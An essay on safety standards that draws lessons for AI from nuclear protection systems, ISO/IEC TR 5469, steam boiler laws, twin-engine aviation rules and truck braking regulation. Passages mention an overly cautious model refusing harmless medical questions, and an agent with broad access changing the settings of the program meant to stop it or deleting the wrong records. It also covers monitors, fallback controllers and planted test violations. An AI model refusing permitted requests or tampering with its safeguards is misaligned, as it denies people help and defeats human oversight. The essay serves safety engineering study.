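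Showing that *c* is small enough by waiting for failures in use would take too long. To show that fewer than one unsafe action in 1,000 has a shared cause, the owner would have to observe about 3,000 unsafe actions without finding one that also disabled the switch. At one unsafe action per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours, which is the test the two-layer design was supposed to avoid. Engineers can provoke some failures deliberately, but they mostly have to argue from the design that the two layers fail independently, citing separate sensors, separate power supplies and different technologies.

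British nuclear regulation similarly limits how much reliability a company may claim for a safety system that depends on software, however carefully the developers worked. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands and a nuclear station needs one in 10 million. More testing would not close the gap, because the company still could not claim a failure rate below the limit. The designers would have to add a second protection system that fails in no more than one in 1,000 of the cases where the first fails.

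The Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems. The primary system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, runs on software, while the secondary system uses hardwired logic. A software fault in the primary system therefore cannot also occur in the secondary, but both designs could still be based on the same mistaken assumption about how the reactor might behave.

### Where ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows AI

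In 2024 ISO and IEC applied this way of thinking to AI in a technical report, TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). An engineer who follows the report first works out what the AI does in relation to the safety function. The report gives six usage levels. The table uses invented examples from a factory that must stop a robot arm when a person comes near.

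| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions | A model watches a camera and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but does not make its decisions | A model checks whether the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | An AI tool derives the rule by which the finished system stops the arm |
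| B2 | Helps only during development, and the function makes no automatic decisions | An AI tool helps to develop a display that advises a human operator |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model plans the arm's route, which changes how often the arm has to stop |
| D | Stays outside the safety function and is separated well enough to have no effect on it | A model on an isolated computer counts finished parts |

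The engineer then classifies the AI technology by how far existing methods can handle it. Engineers can apply the existing functional safety standards to Class I technology. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk as much as necessary. For Class III, nobody knows an adequate set of methods. A single product may contain more than one class. The ordinary program libraries beneath a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

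The engineer finally combines the technology's class with its usage level. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level, and Class II needs extra requirements suited to its level. For Class III, which is AI that nobody knows how to make safe, the report offers no acceptable route at levels A1 to C. But at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function, existing standards are enough for every class, and the AI may even keep learning while in use, which the report rules out elsewhere.

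*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a system that warns operators how leaking hydrogen may spread. The designers put the AI at level D because an independent emergency shutdown built from conventional logic protects the site. They note that faults may trigger unnecessary action but will not compromise safety.

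Level D may be too lenient here. TR 5469 gives AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C, and the emergency shutdown might have to act more often if operators trust a reassuring forecast. The shutdown can probably cope with that, but the case shows that choosing a usage level requires judging how people will behave as well as how the system is wired.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises TR 5469 for describing AI as a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that consults it, for example to make a prediction. He compares this with an experimental NASA fighter aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls so that the pilot could keep flying normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Because the network produced commands rather than predictions, Ladkin concludes that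 the report's reasoning does not apply to it. He examined only one kind of output that the report mentions, so his counterexample shows a gap in the description more than a flaw in the usage levels. But a committee that describes AI too narrowly may leave out some of the systems that most need rules.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin points out that courts and other outsiders may largely ignore this distinction, since they treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

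### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

A successor that sets requirements, TS 22440, is being drafted in three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's notice for the first part, lists requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI, and for AI that helps engineers design or check safety functions. Companies are to use this part alongside the existing standards. The second part has the same scope but offers guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, and the third part contains examples. BSI says the drafting group includes experts from the ISO and IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety.

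The series is unfinished. Comments on the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Reynolds & Moore's *iso iec ts 22440 inside the standard* (2026) announces a webinar on 30 June for which a member of the drafting group was still working from a draft. The hydrogen paper described the document as under development in October.

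Ladkin expects TS 22440 to be much more detailed than the report and to explain how engineers may use "encapsulated" neural networks, which are enclosed in a larger system that constrains them. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the group's direction shortly before it met in Sydney. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) worried about people who put data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely. He wanted AI developers to manage their requirements, control their versions and prove that their concept is valid. These demands are typical of a process standard, and developers can meet them before anyone knows the system's failure rate.

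Kindermann also raised a difficulty with refusing AI altogether. He thought that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that one day an engineer might have to explain why they had not used AI that would have prevented an accident.

### Four standards for cars

Carmakers split the problem between several documents. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI, which might lead engineers to check whether the training images included enough pedestrians at dusk. UL 4600 covers the safety case, an organised argument, supported by evidence, that the automated vehicle as a whole is acceptably safe. *Re-imagining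 ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes much of this division, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers must use ISO/PAS 8800 together with the two older ISO standards.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person.

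A new international project led by Chinese and American experts aims to supply such numbers. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that automated driving must fail no more than once in 10,000 operating hours, and that engineers must divide this allowance among the AI subsystems.

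How strict that limit is depends on what counts as a failure. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's cars have had about one crash with serious injuries per 3.6 million hours, so one per 10,000 hours would be a very lax limit for serious crashes. It would be a reasonable limit for mistakes that another part of the car normally catches, like the overheating in the reactor example.

### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

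Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to making AI itself safe. To show that a neural network is safe enough for a critical task, engineers have to restrict it or check each of its outputs against rules, and either can remove the advantages of using AI. Winther and Fredriksen would rather let the AI perform as well as it can and rely on something else for safety.

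One design adds AI to a plant that already has a working controller and an independent safety function. In each control cycle, a monitor checks the state of the plant and gives control to either the AI or the old controller. If the AI starts to push the plant towards its limits, the old controller takes over. If the old controller fails too, the safety function shuts the plant down, as it would have before the AI was installed. The engineers have to show only that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function.

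In this arrangement, a bad AI model makes the plant unreliable but does not make it unsafe. A model that overheated the reactor once a week would stop production each time, and the owner would soon want to replace it. Winther and Fredriksen consider unreliability a much easier problem, because the owner can manage it with less rigorous evidence.

Their second design is for plants without an independent safety function, where the monitor and the old controller must keep the plant safe themselves. Engineers must show that the monitor will detect trouble early enough, that the old controller can recover from whatever state the plant is in when it takes over, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. The design works only if the plant changes slowly enough. The old controller may have several minutes to recover with a large tank of warm water, but less than a second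 with a car on a motorway.

In Winther and Fredriksen's example of a car, AI would handle cruise control, and radar or laser sensors with simple rules would handle collision avoidance. That is sensible for a car with an attentive driver, but the approach becomes difficult for a driverless car, which needs to recognise the objects in front of it and predict what they will do. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving.

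Companies can also remove the protection. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin's 2024 paper recounts that the car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept reclassifying her. Volvo had fitted the car with an automatic braking system, but Uber had disabled it in favour of its own, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. Nobody can be sure that Volvo's system would have saved her, but a standard that relies on a separate protective function also has to prevent people from switching it off.

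### Hazards that no simple device can detect

The method works for the reactor because turning off the heat puts it in a known safe state, and a cheap sensor can detect when that is necessary. Winther and Fredriksen limit their argument to AI that controls physical systems, where both conditions are common. Both are less common where the AI produces words or decisions.

The hospital's dictation software falls in between. A conventional program could compare every dose in a note with the drug's maximum and hold any note with a higher dose until a pharmacist had reviewed it. This would catch many tenfold overdoses. But it would miss a dose of 20 milligrams that should have been 10 if both were within the normal range, so the hospital would have to measure what share of the errors the program detects before counting it as a safeguard.

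No instrument measures whether a medical chatbot's answer is right for the person who asked. Refusing to answer is not always safe, since it may delay someone in an emergency. A company can have a second AI model check the first model's answers, but it then has to establish the second model's reliability and show that the two do not miss the same errors. Mohseni and colleagues explain that monitors for ordinary software use fixed rules to detect crashes and hardware errors, whereas detecting a wrong prediction is a different kind of problem. They add that a neural network's confidence score is not a reliable sign of its mistakes.

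Simple devices can still limit some of what a general-purpose agent does. A bank can refuse any payment above £500 that a person has not approved, and a company can keep backups that the agent cannot delete. These limits hold however often the agent makes mistakes, so a committee could require them today. They do little against harm from many permitted steps, such as 1,000 wrong payments of £400, unless someone has foreseen the pattern and set a limit on the total.

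An agent with broad access to a company's computers may be able to change the settings of the program meant to stop it, in which case the two no longer fail independently. TR 5469's level D requires enough separation to prevent this. But an agent is useful largely because it can reach other systems, and a company that isolated it enough to meet level D might have little reason to use it.

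## Boilers and twin-engine aircraft: rules written before the machines were reliable

Engineers trust relief valves and cut-off switches because earlier generations learned, often from accidents, how such devices fail. In the early nineteenth century nobody understood steam boiler failures that well, and in the 1950s aircraft engines stopped in flight far more often than they do now. Governments still wrote safety rules for both. Their histories test the necessity argument's claim that standards can come before reliability and help produce it.

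### Two laws for exploding steamboats

Steamboat traffic on the Mississippi and its tributaries grew quickly from the 1820s, and the boilers often exploded. After an explosion killed some 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study the causes. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The institute's team disproved a popular theory that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and people were still arguing about the causes a decade later.

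Congress first acted in 1838, after a boiler explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati. Its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. The inspector only had to give an opinion on whether the boiler was sound and fit for use. The law set no pressure limit and required no test, and the owner paid the inspector's five-dollar fee. If a boiler exploded, the law presumed the owner negligent, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

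The U.S. Congress's 1852 amending act was far more specific. It limited a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron plate, to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch (psi), and inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this one. Every year they filled each boiler with water and pumped it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that burst during the test did little damage. Makers had to stamp their iron plates with their name and the quality of the iron, and engineers needed a licence. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve could go to prison for 18 months.

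Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. The table converts their yearly rates into totals.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before the first law took full effect | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52, under the first law | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
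| 1853–60, under the second law | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

Travel was already getting safer before 1852, so the second law did not cause all of the fall in explosions after that year. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trends forward and found that explosions in 1853 would have been more than four times as frequent as they were. By 1860 the projected rate was only 1.7 times the actual one. This suggests that the law brought forward some improvements that would have come later without it, which still saved many lives.

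They found no significant effect from the 1838 law, although the explosion rate fell by more than half afterward. With 36 yearly figures and a strong downward trend, their method could easily have missed a modest effect. A large effect would be surprising, since the law required so little of inspectors.

The death counts are uncertain. Scientific American reported 80 deaths from steamboat explosions in 1860 and 45 more in a late accident, a total close to the 111 in the western rivers data. But an encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, gives more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the second law, while the western rivers data give 238 for all of 1852. Accidents on other waters may explain part of the difference.

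Better equipment also helped. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the boiler's water pump ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning while the water level fell, and the exposed metal grew hot and weak. Shortly before 1852, many owners fitted a separate pump, called a "doctor" because it cured this problem. Glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends spread at about the same time. The second law probably accelerated some of these improvements, since inventors took out about 30 patents for steam gauges in the 1850s and almost none before.

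The law didn't prevent the worst accident. In April 1865, three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,200 people on board, and more than 1,500 died.

### How a margin replaces knowledge

The drafters of the 1852 law could not calculate when a given boiler would burst. They could estimate the pressure that a sound one should withstand and keep well below it. Engineers call the ratio between the two the factor of safety. National Board's *NB-132*, a much later set of model rules for American states, gives the calculation for an old riveted boiler:

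maximum working pressure = (*S* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*)

*S* is the strength of the metal, *t* the thickness of the plate and *R* the radius of the boiler. *E* is the share of the plate's strength that remains at the riveted seam, and *F* is the factor of safety, which must be at least 5. If the metal's strength is unknown, the inspector assumes 45,000 psi for wrought iron and 55,000 psi for steel.

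The same formula shows how much margin the 1852 law left. If the seam kept 70 per cent of the plate's strength, the standard boiler should have burst at about 375 psi:

(45,000 × 0.25 × 0.7) / 21 = 375

Its limit of 110 psi therefore gave a factor of safety of about 3.4, well below the later minimum.

The margin covers errors that nobody has measured. Suppose that a boiler has a factor of 5, but the iron is 20 per cent weaker than assumed, rust has removed 30 per cent of its thickness, and a faulty gauge lets the pressure rise 25 per cent above the limit. The real factor is then

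5 × 0.8 × 0.7 / 1.25 = 2.24

and the boiler holds. But if a hidden crack also runs through three-quarters of the remaining metal at the seam, the factor falls to 0.56 and the boiler bursts. A factor of safety is not a failure rate. A factor of 5 does not mean that one boiler in any particular number will explode, and a committee can choose it without knowing that number.

Experience guides the choice of safety factor. NB-132 raises the factor to 8 for one common type of boiler if it has an overlapping seam more than 12 feet long, and lets inspectors raise the factor for any boiler in poor condition. *Lap Joint Explosions*, an engineers' paper from the early twentieth century, discusses a boiler with a calculated factor of 6, which the British rules of the time would have accepted unless the difficulty of inspecting such a boiler justified a larger margin.

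### Brockton and the boiler codes

The steamboat laws did not cover the boilers in factories and sawmills. Scientific American complained in *Boiler Explosions* in 1869 that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and that they had almost no supervision. Insurers provided some supervision by inspecting the boilers they covered. One insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, recorded 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The engineering handbook *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887.

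The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) puts the number of American boilers in 1890 at about 100,000, so very roughly one in 500 exploded each year. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that typical engine working pressure rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890. Owners had used much of the improvement in boilers to get more work out of them rather than to make them safer.

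On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Hartford Steam Boiler's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) reports that the company had insured and inspected the boiler since 1891. The boiler had passed a water test at 150 psi when new, and in December 1904 an inspector had found no defects and declared it perfectly safe.

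If the plates were ordinary steel and the seam kept 70 per cent of their strength, the formula gives a bursting pressure of about 400 psi, far above the test pressure. But the edges of the plates overlapped at the seam, so the shell was not quite round there, and each change in pressure bent it slightly. Over the years a crack could grow from the surface where the plates touched. The inspector could not see it from either side, and it did not leak until it had gone right through. Five boiler experts told the inquest that no known test would have found such a crack.

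The district attorney blamed the man who had devised this type of boiler. Jim Templin, a steam enthusiast commenting on a reposted copy of the report, argues instead that the cracks came from punching the rivet holes, which hardened the surrounding metal. He says that thousands of boilers with overlapping seams ran safely. He suspects that regulators turned against the seam because an inspector could see it, whereas nobody could tell from a finished boiler how its maker had cut the holes. If he is right, the rule worked by using a visible feature as a substitute for the real cause.

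After the explosion, a five-member board wrote a short set of rules, which Massachusetts adopted. The rules limited pressures, for example to 25 psi for cast-iron boilers, and covered rivets and the metal plugs that melt when the water runs low. They still could not guarantee that a boiler's gauge worked. In December 1910, a second-hand boiler exploded at an ice company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, and killed 17 people. A state inspector had approved the boiler for 70 psi, but its pressure gauge was faulty.

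ASME published a national boiler code in 1915, despite opposition from some boiler makers and railway managers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The code grew from 114 small pages in the first edition to more than 16,000 large ones in the 2001 edition. By ASME's count, 49 American states and every Canadian province have written parts of it into law.

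ASME says equipment built to the code has an outstanding safety record, but gives no explosion counts to support this. Boiler explosions did become very rare during the twentieth century. Over the same period, makers switched from riveting to welding, steel improved, insurers kept inspecting, and factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The code required only some of these changes, so it is unclear how much the code itself reduced explosions. The steamboat figures are better evidence that a rule written in partial ignorance can save lives, because they account for traffic and earlier trends.

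### An hour from the nearest airport

Aviation regulators first limited where aircraft could fly. In 1953 the American authorities required airliners with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the aircraft's speed with one engine stopped. They exempted three-engine jets in 1964, but twin-engine aircraft still had to take long detours when crossing oceans, or not cross them.

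Jet engines turned out to be much more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s. Airlines learned this by flying twin-engine jets every day on short routes, where a pilot who shut down an engine could usually land soon afterwards. The 60-minute rule therefore let them find out how often engines stopped without exposing many passengers to an engine failure far out over an ocean.

In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing approved twin-engine aircraft to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, under rules known as ETOPS. It extended the limit to 180 minutes in 1988, which opened nearly all the world's air routes to twin-engine aircraft. For each limit, the FAA set a maximum engine shutdown rate, averaged over all aircraft worldwide with the same airframe and engine combination. It normally wanted about 250,000 engine hours of experience before judging the rate. An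 airline also needed about a year of flying at 120 minutes before it could apply for 180.

Let *r* be the chance that an engine shuts down in any one hour, and *D* the number of hours needed to reach an airport. Either engine can stop first, so the chance of a first shutdown is 2*r* per hour of flight. The remaining engine then has to run for *D* hours, with a chance of about *rD* of stopping before the aircraft lands. If the two shutdowns are independent, the risk of losing both engines is about

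2*r* × *rD* = 2*r*²*D*

for each hour of flight. This assumes that the aircraft is always as far from an airport as the rules allow, which overstates the risk on most routes. However, the formula ignores the extra strain on the remaining engine.

| Time from an airport | Maximum shutdown rate | Risk of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours | 1 in 100 million flight hours |
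| 180 minutes | 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours | 1 in 420 million flight hours |
| 330 minutes, under rules from 2007 | 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours | 1 in 910 million flight hours |

In the formula, risk is proportional to the distance from an airport and to the square of the shutdown rate, so an aircraft whose engines shut down half as often can fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk. The FAA allowed less extra distance than the formula would permit. Aircraft at the 180-minute limit may fly one and a half times as far from an airport as those at the 120-minute limit, but their calculated risk is about a quarter as high.

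This calculation avoids an impossible test. By the rule of three, airlines would need 300 million flight hours without a double failure to show directly that the risk was below one in 100 million hours. Shutdowns of a single engine are common enough to count. At the 180-minute threshold, 250,000 engine hours should produce about five. With so few shutdowns, the true rate could easily be twice the observed rate, which would quadruple the calculated risk. Engineers therefore also investigated the cause of each shutdown and corrected it where they could.

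### When both engines stop for the same reason

The multiplication fails if a single cause can stop both engines, as with the reactor's controller and cut-off switch. In 1983 mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet leaving Miami for the Bahamas, so the third engine gave no protection. All three lost their oil and stopped, and the crew restarted one just in time to land.

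If even one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the risk at the 180-minute threshold would be roughly one double failure in 25 million hours, about 17 times the figure in the table. The ETOPS rules therefore discourage airlines from letting the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit.

Such measures reduce shared failures but cannot rule them out. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus began leaking fuel over the Atlantic because mechanics had fitted a mismatched part. The crew unknowingly fed fuel from the undamaged side into the leak, and both engines ran out of fuel. The pilots glided the plane about 120 kilometres to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived.

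The FAA also made an exception to its demand for experience. In 1995 it approved the first Boeing 777 for routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, before any airline had carried passengers in it. Boeing and the engine maker would have needed about 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown to prove by testing alone that the engines met the threshold, far more than they could run. Instead, they showed how the design dealt with the causes of earlier shutdowns, and supported this with 1,000 test flights and an engine test of 3,000 simulated flights. Regulators accepted this evidence because they understood why earlier engines had stopped.

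ETOPS only partly supports the idea that standards produce reliability. Engine makers had strong commercial reasons to improve their engines anyway, and by 1985 airlines already had the evidence that justified a longer limit. But the rules also rewarded reliability by letting airlines with good records fly shorter routes across the ocean. They also made airlines monitor their engines more closely, for example by tracking how much oil each one used.

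### Margins and counts for AI

Nancy Leveson compared early high-pressure steam engines with computer software in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). According to a passage quoted in *Steam coming out of your subroutines?*, people have invented very useful and potentially dangerous machines before and can learn from what happened. As with boilers and twin-engine aircraft, companies put AI to wide use before anyone understood its failures well, but the two methods do not apply to it equally well.

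A factor of safety requires a quantity that people can measure and reduce, like the pressure in a boiler, and language models have no such quantity. If a committee banned the release of any model that scored above a fifth of some dangerous score on a test of hacking skill, a model at that limit would not necessarily be a fifth as dangerous, because one new skill might turn a harmless model into a capable attacker.

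Safety margins make more sense for limits on what a model can access. If a company could survive losing £100,000 in a day, it could limit its AI purchasing agent to spending £20,000 a day, which leaves a factor of 5 for mistakes in the estimate. Nobody can calculate a similar margin for advice about medicines or for leaked secrets.

Rules that extend permission as evidence accumulates are easier to apply to AI. California already issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and opening them to the public. Crashes, like engine shutdowns, can be seen and counted, and a regulator can keep the cars in one city until the crash figures justify expanding to a second.

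For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a single engine shutdown might be a forbidden action that a separate safeguard blocks. A company could count these blocked actions per 1,000 hours of work and give the agent more freedom as the rate fell. But a pilot always notices when an engine stops, whereas a company may never learn that an agent deleted the wrong records. A low count could mean that the agent behaves well or that the safeguard misses most of its mistakes. The company could check the safeguard by planting known violations.

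The FAA's figures also applied to a stable design. Engines of one type share the same parts, and engineers assess a modification before airlines fit it. An airline had to spend a year flying under the 120-minute limit before moving to 180 minutes, and AI models often change in less time than that. A regulator could carry some evidence over from one model to the next, as the FAA did for the 777. But developers would have to know why the old model failed and show that they had fixed the cause in the new one, which they can rarely do for language models.

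The boiler and aircraft rules also depended on the power to withdraw permission. An inspector could refuse a boiler its certificate, and the FAA could reduce how far twin-engine aircraft were allowed to fly from an airport if engine shutdowns increased. A regulator can do the same with a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so evidence from a limited trial would have to justify permanent release.

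## Antilock brakes and tyre-pressure warnings: acting early and waiting

The boiler and aircraft rules limited machines that people were already using. A regulator can also order manufacturers to fit a new safety device, but it must decide how much evidence to collect first. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, made opposite choices in two such cases. In the 1970s it required trucks to brake so sharply that they needed antilock devices, before anyone knew how well the devices would last on the road. In 1981 it dropped a plan for tyre-pressure warnings because the devices were not good enough, and Congress ordered it to require the warnings 19 years later.

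### Standard No. 121

When a driver brakes too hard, the wheels can lock and slide. Sliding front wheels no longer steer, and sliding rear wheels can make a tractor and its trailer fold together (jackknifing). An antilock device senses that a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake so that the tyre grips again.

In 1970 NHTSA proposed Standard No. 121 for trucks and buses with air brakes. A truck travelling at 60 mph on a dry surface would have to stop within 217 feet, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking any wheel for more than a moment. NHTSA always maintained that this was a performance standard and did not require antilock devices. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) that manufacturers could not in practice comply without them. Many trucks also needed much stronger front brakes.

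NHTSA lengthened the permitted distance four times.

| Year | Stopping distance from 60 mph | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 217 feet (66 m) | Original proposal |
| 1971 | 245 feet (75 m) | To match the grip of the test surface |
| 1974 | 258 feet (79 m) | To allow for variation in production |
| 1975 | 277 feet (84 m) | To let manufacturers weaken the front brakes |
| 1976 | 293 feet (89 m) | Some trucks built to comply handled badly |

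The standard took effect for trucks in March 1975, so the new trucks were already on the road when NHTSA made the last two changes. Much of the difficulty came from variation between mass-produced trucks. General Motors reported that the stopping distances of similar trucks could differ by as much as 20 per cent, so a manufacturer might have to design the best of them to stop in about 204 feet to keep the worst within 245. Manufacturers therefore fitted stronger brakes than the standard seemed to require, and those brakes could pull a truck to one side.

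### What happened on the road

NHTSA began receiving complaints in early 1974. Valves and wiring failed, and radio interference made some antilock devices malfunction, causing brakes to fail without warning. The lamp that should have signalled a fault stayed dark on some trucks and flashed continuously on others, where drivers or fleet managers disconnected it. When its new buses arrived, the bus company Greyhound disconnected their antilock devices.

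Truck users did not always report faults, so some companies checked for them. General Motors found that 59 per cent of the antilock systems in a spot check were not working. The haulage company Consolidated Freightways found malfunctions in 65 per cent of the devices it checked on its trailers, and in 48 per cent of trailers in a later survey in March 1976. These checks covered few vehicles, and nobody had drawn a random national sample.

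NHTSA's own evidence was weaker still. Its lawyers admitted that it had done almost no reliability testing before the standard took effect, except for an earlier study that did not include stops from higher speeds. It relied on assurances from some manufacturers, the lack of accidents blamed on antilock devices, and a trial of three tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975. Even if all three had worked perfectly, the trial would have ruled out only fault rates above about 63 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − 0.63)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.05.

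### What the court struck down

The truck maker Paccar and two trade associations challenged the standard. The Ninth Circuit agreed with NHTSA that trucks needed better brakes and that shorter, more stable stops were reasonable goals. But it held that NHTSA had put the standard into force before manufacturers could reasonably be expected to meet it.

The decision removed the 60 mph stopping distances and the ban on locked wheels for trucks and trailers. Levin (1978) explained in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from NHTSA to a trailer maker, that the rest of the standard remained in force, including its requirements for brake response times and laboratory brake tests.

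The court also set out what a regulator must know before it enforces such a rule. NHTSA had to establish "with all reasonable probability" that its rules did not make the roads more dangerous than before. This is a comparison with older trucks, so it does not require anyone to prove that a device almost never fails. Let *q* be the share of trucks whose antilock device is not working, *B* the harm that a working device prevents on each truck, and *H* the extra harm from stronger brakes when the device is not working. The rule makes the roads safer on average only if

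(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *H*

If 60 per cent of the devices are not working, *B* must be more than one and a half times *H*. Nobody had measured either, so the field checks showed only that the new trucks might be more dangerous than the old ones.

NHTSA never accepted that antilock devices could make roads less safe, according to Levin's letter, but it conceded that repair shops could now legally disconnect them. American manufacturers largely stopped making them for trucks. NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995) reports that one supplier, A-C Sparkplug, went from about 180,000 units a year before the decision to about 500 in 1984. Acting early may therefore have delayed the technology in the United States by damaging its reputation. It is also possible that, without the standard, few American trucks would have had antilock brakes in those years.

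### A standard can precede the device but not the test

The decision did not require regulators to wait until a device is ready. It cited a 1972 appeals court ruling, the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, on the requirement that later led most carmakers to fit airbags. The carmakers had argued that NHTSA could require only what they could readily install with existing technology. The Sixth Circuit rejected this because it would have let NHTSA require improvements only after manufacturers had made them voluntarily, and Congress had passed the law because voluntary improvement had failed.

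NHTSA could not demand the impossible or put a company out of business. If a device still needed work as the deadline approached, NHTSA had to consider postponing, changing or abandoning the requirement. It postponed Standard No. 121 several times, but the Ninth Circuit thought it should have listened to the requests for one more delay.

The carmakers won on a different point. The law required standards to be "stated in objective terms", and the Sixth Circuit took this to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions. The court also required a rational procedure for deciding whether a car complied, based on instrument readings rather than people's opinions.

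The crash-test dummy did not meet this definition. Its specification allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, so a car could pass with one dummy and fail with another. NHTSA promised not to penalise a manufacturer if the difference was due to the dummies, but somebody would still have had to judge whether it was. The court struck down the dummy specification and delayed the requirement until a reasonable time after NHTSA had written a better specification. It held that NHTSA could make manufacturers develop a new safety device, but not the test for it at the same time.

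Judge William Miller dissented from this part of the ruling. He thought "objective" should simply mean "measurable", and he warned that the majority would indefinitely postpone a device that could save many lives. One of the requirements was that no part of the dummy should leave the car as it rolled over. He pointed out that anyone could check this by eye, but that it would fail the majority's definition because no instrument was involved.

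The Chrysler ruling allows a standard to come before the technology, which contradicts the order of events in the presupposition argument. But the ruling also requires a sound test from the start, which Stanovsky and colleagues say AI lacks.

### Testing a model whose answers vary

The Sixth Circuit's definition applies to American vehicle standards and does not bind AI standards, but it is a useful check on them. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer on one run and a dangerous answer on the next. Two laboratories that ask each question only once can follow the same procedure and reach opposite verdicts.

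A tester can sometimes switch off the randomness, but the test then covers a setting that customers may not use. Defining the result as a rate is usually better. Suppose a standard allows at most 10 dangerous answers in 1,000 runs. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent will pass about 99 per cent of the time, a model with a rate of 2 per cent about 1 per cent of the time, and a model exactly at the limit about 58 per cent of the time. The verdicts are therefore consistent except for models near the limit, where more runs would help.

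A developer who wants to be sure of passing will aim well below the limit, as the truck manufacturers did, and this could have side effects. The trucks' brakes were too strong, and an overly cautious model may refuse to answer harmless medical questions.

The number of attempts that a standard allows also matters. The Tenth Circuit's *Washington v. Department of Transportation* (1996), a ruling on a later version of Standard No. 121, notes that a truck passes the stopping test if it succeeds at least once in six tries. Allowing several tries makes sense if the aim is to find out what the brakes can do, since the driver may make a poor stop. The same rule would be useless for AI safety, because a model that gave a dangerous answer half the time would pass about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.98).

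NHTSA's later test of antilock brakes on a slippery curve is a better pattern for AI standards, because the truck must stay in its lane on all three stops. Three runs would be far too few for an AI model, though, because one that gave a dangerous answer one time in ten would pass all three 73 per cent of the time.

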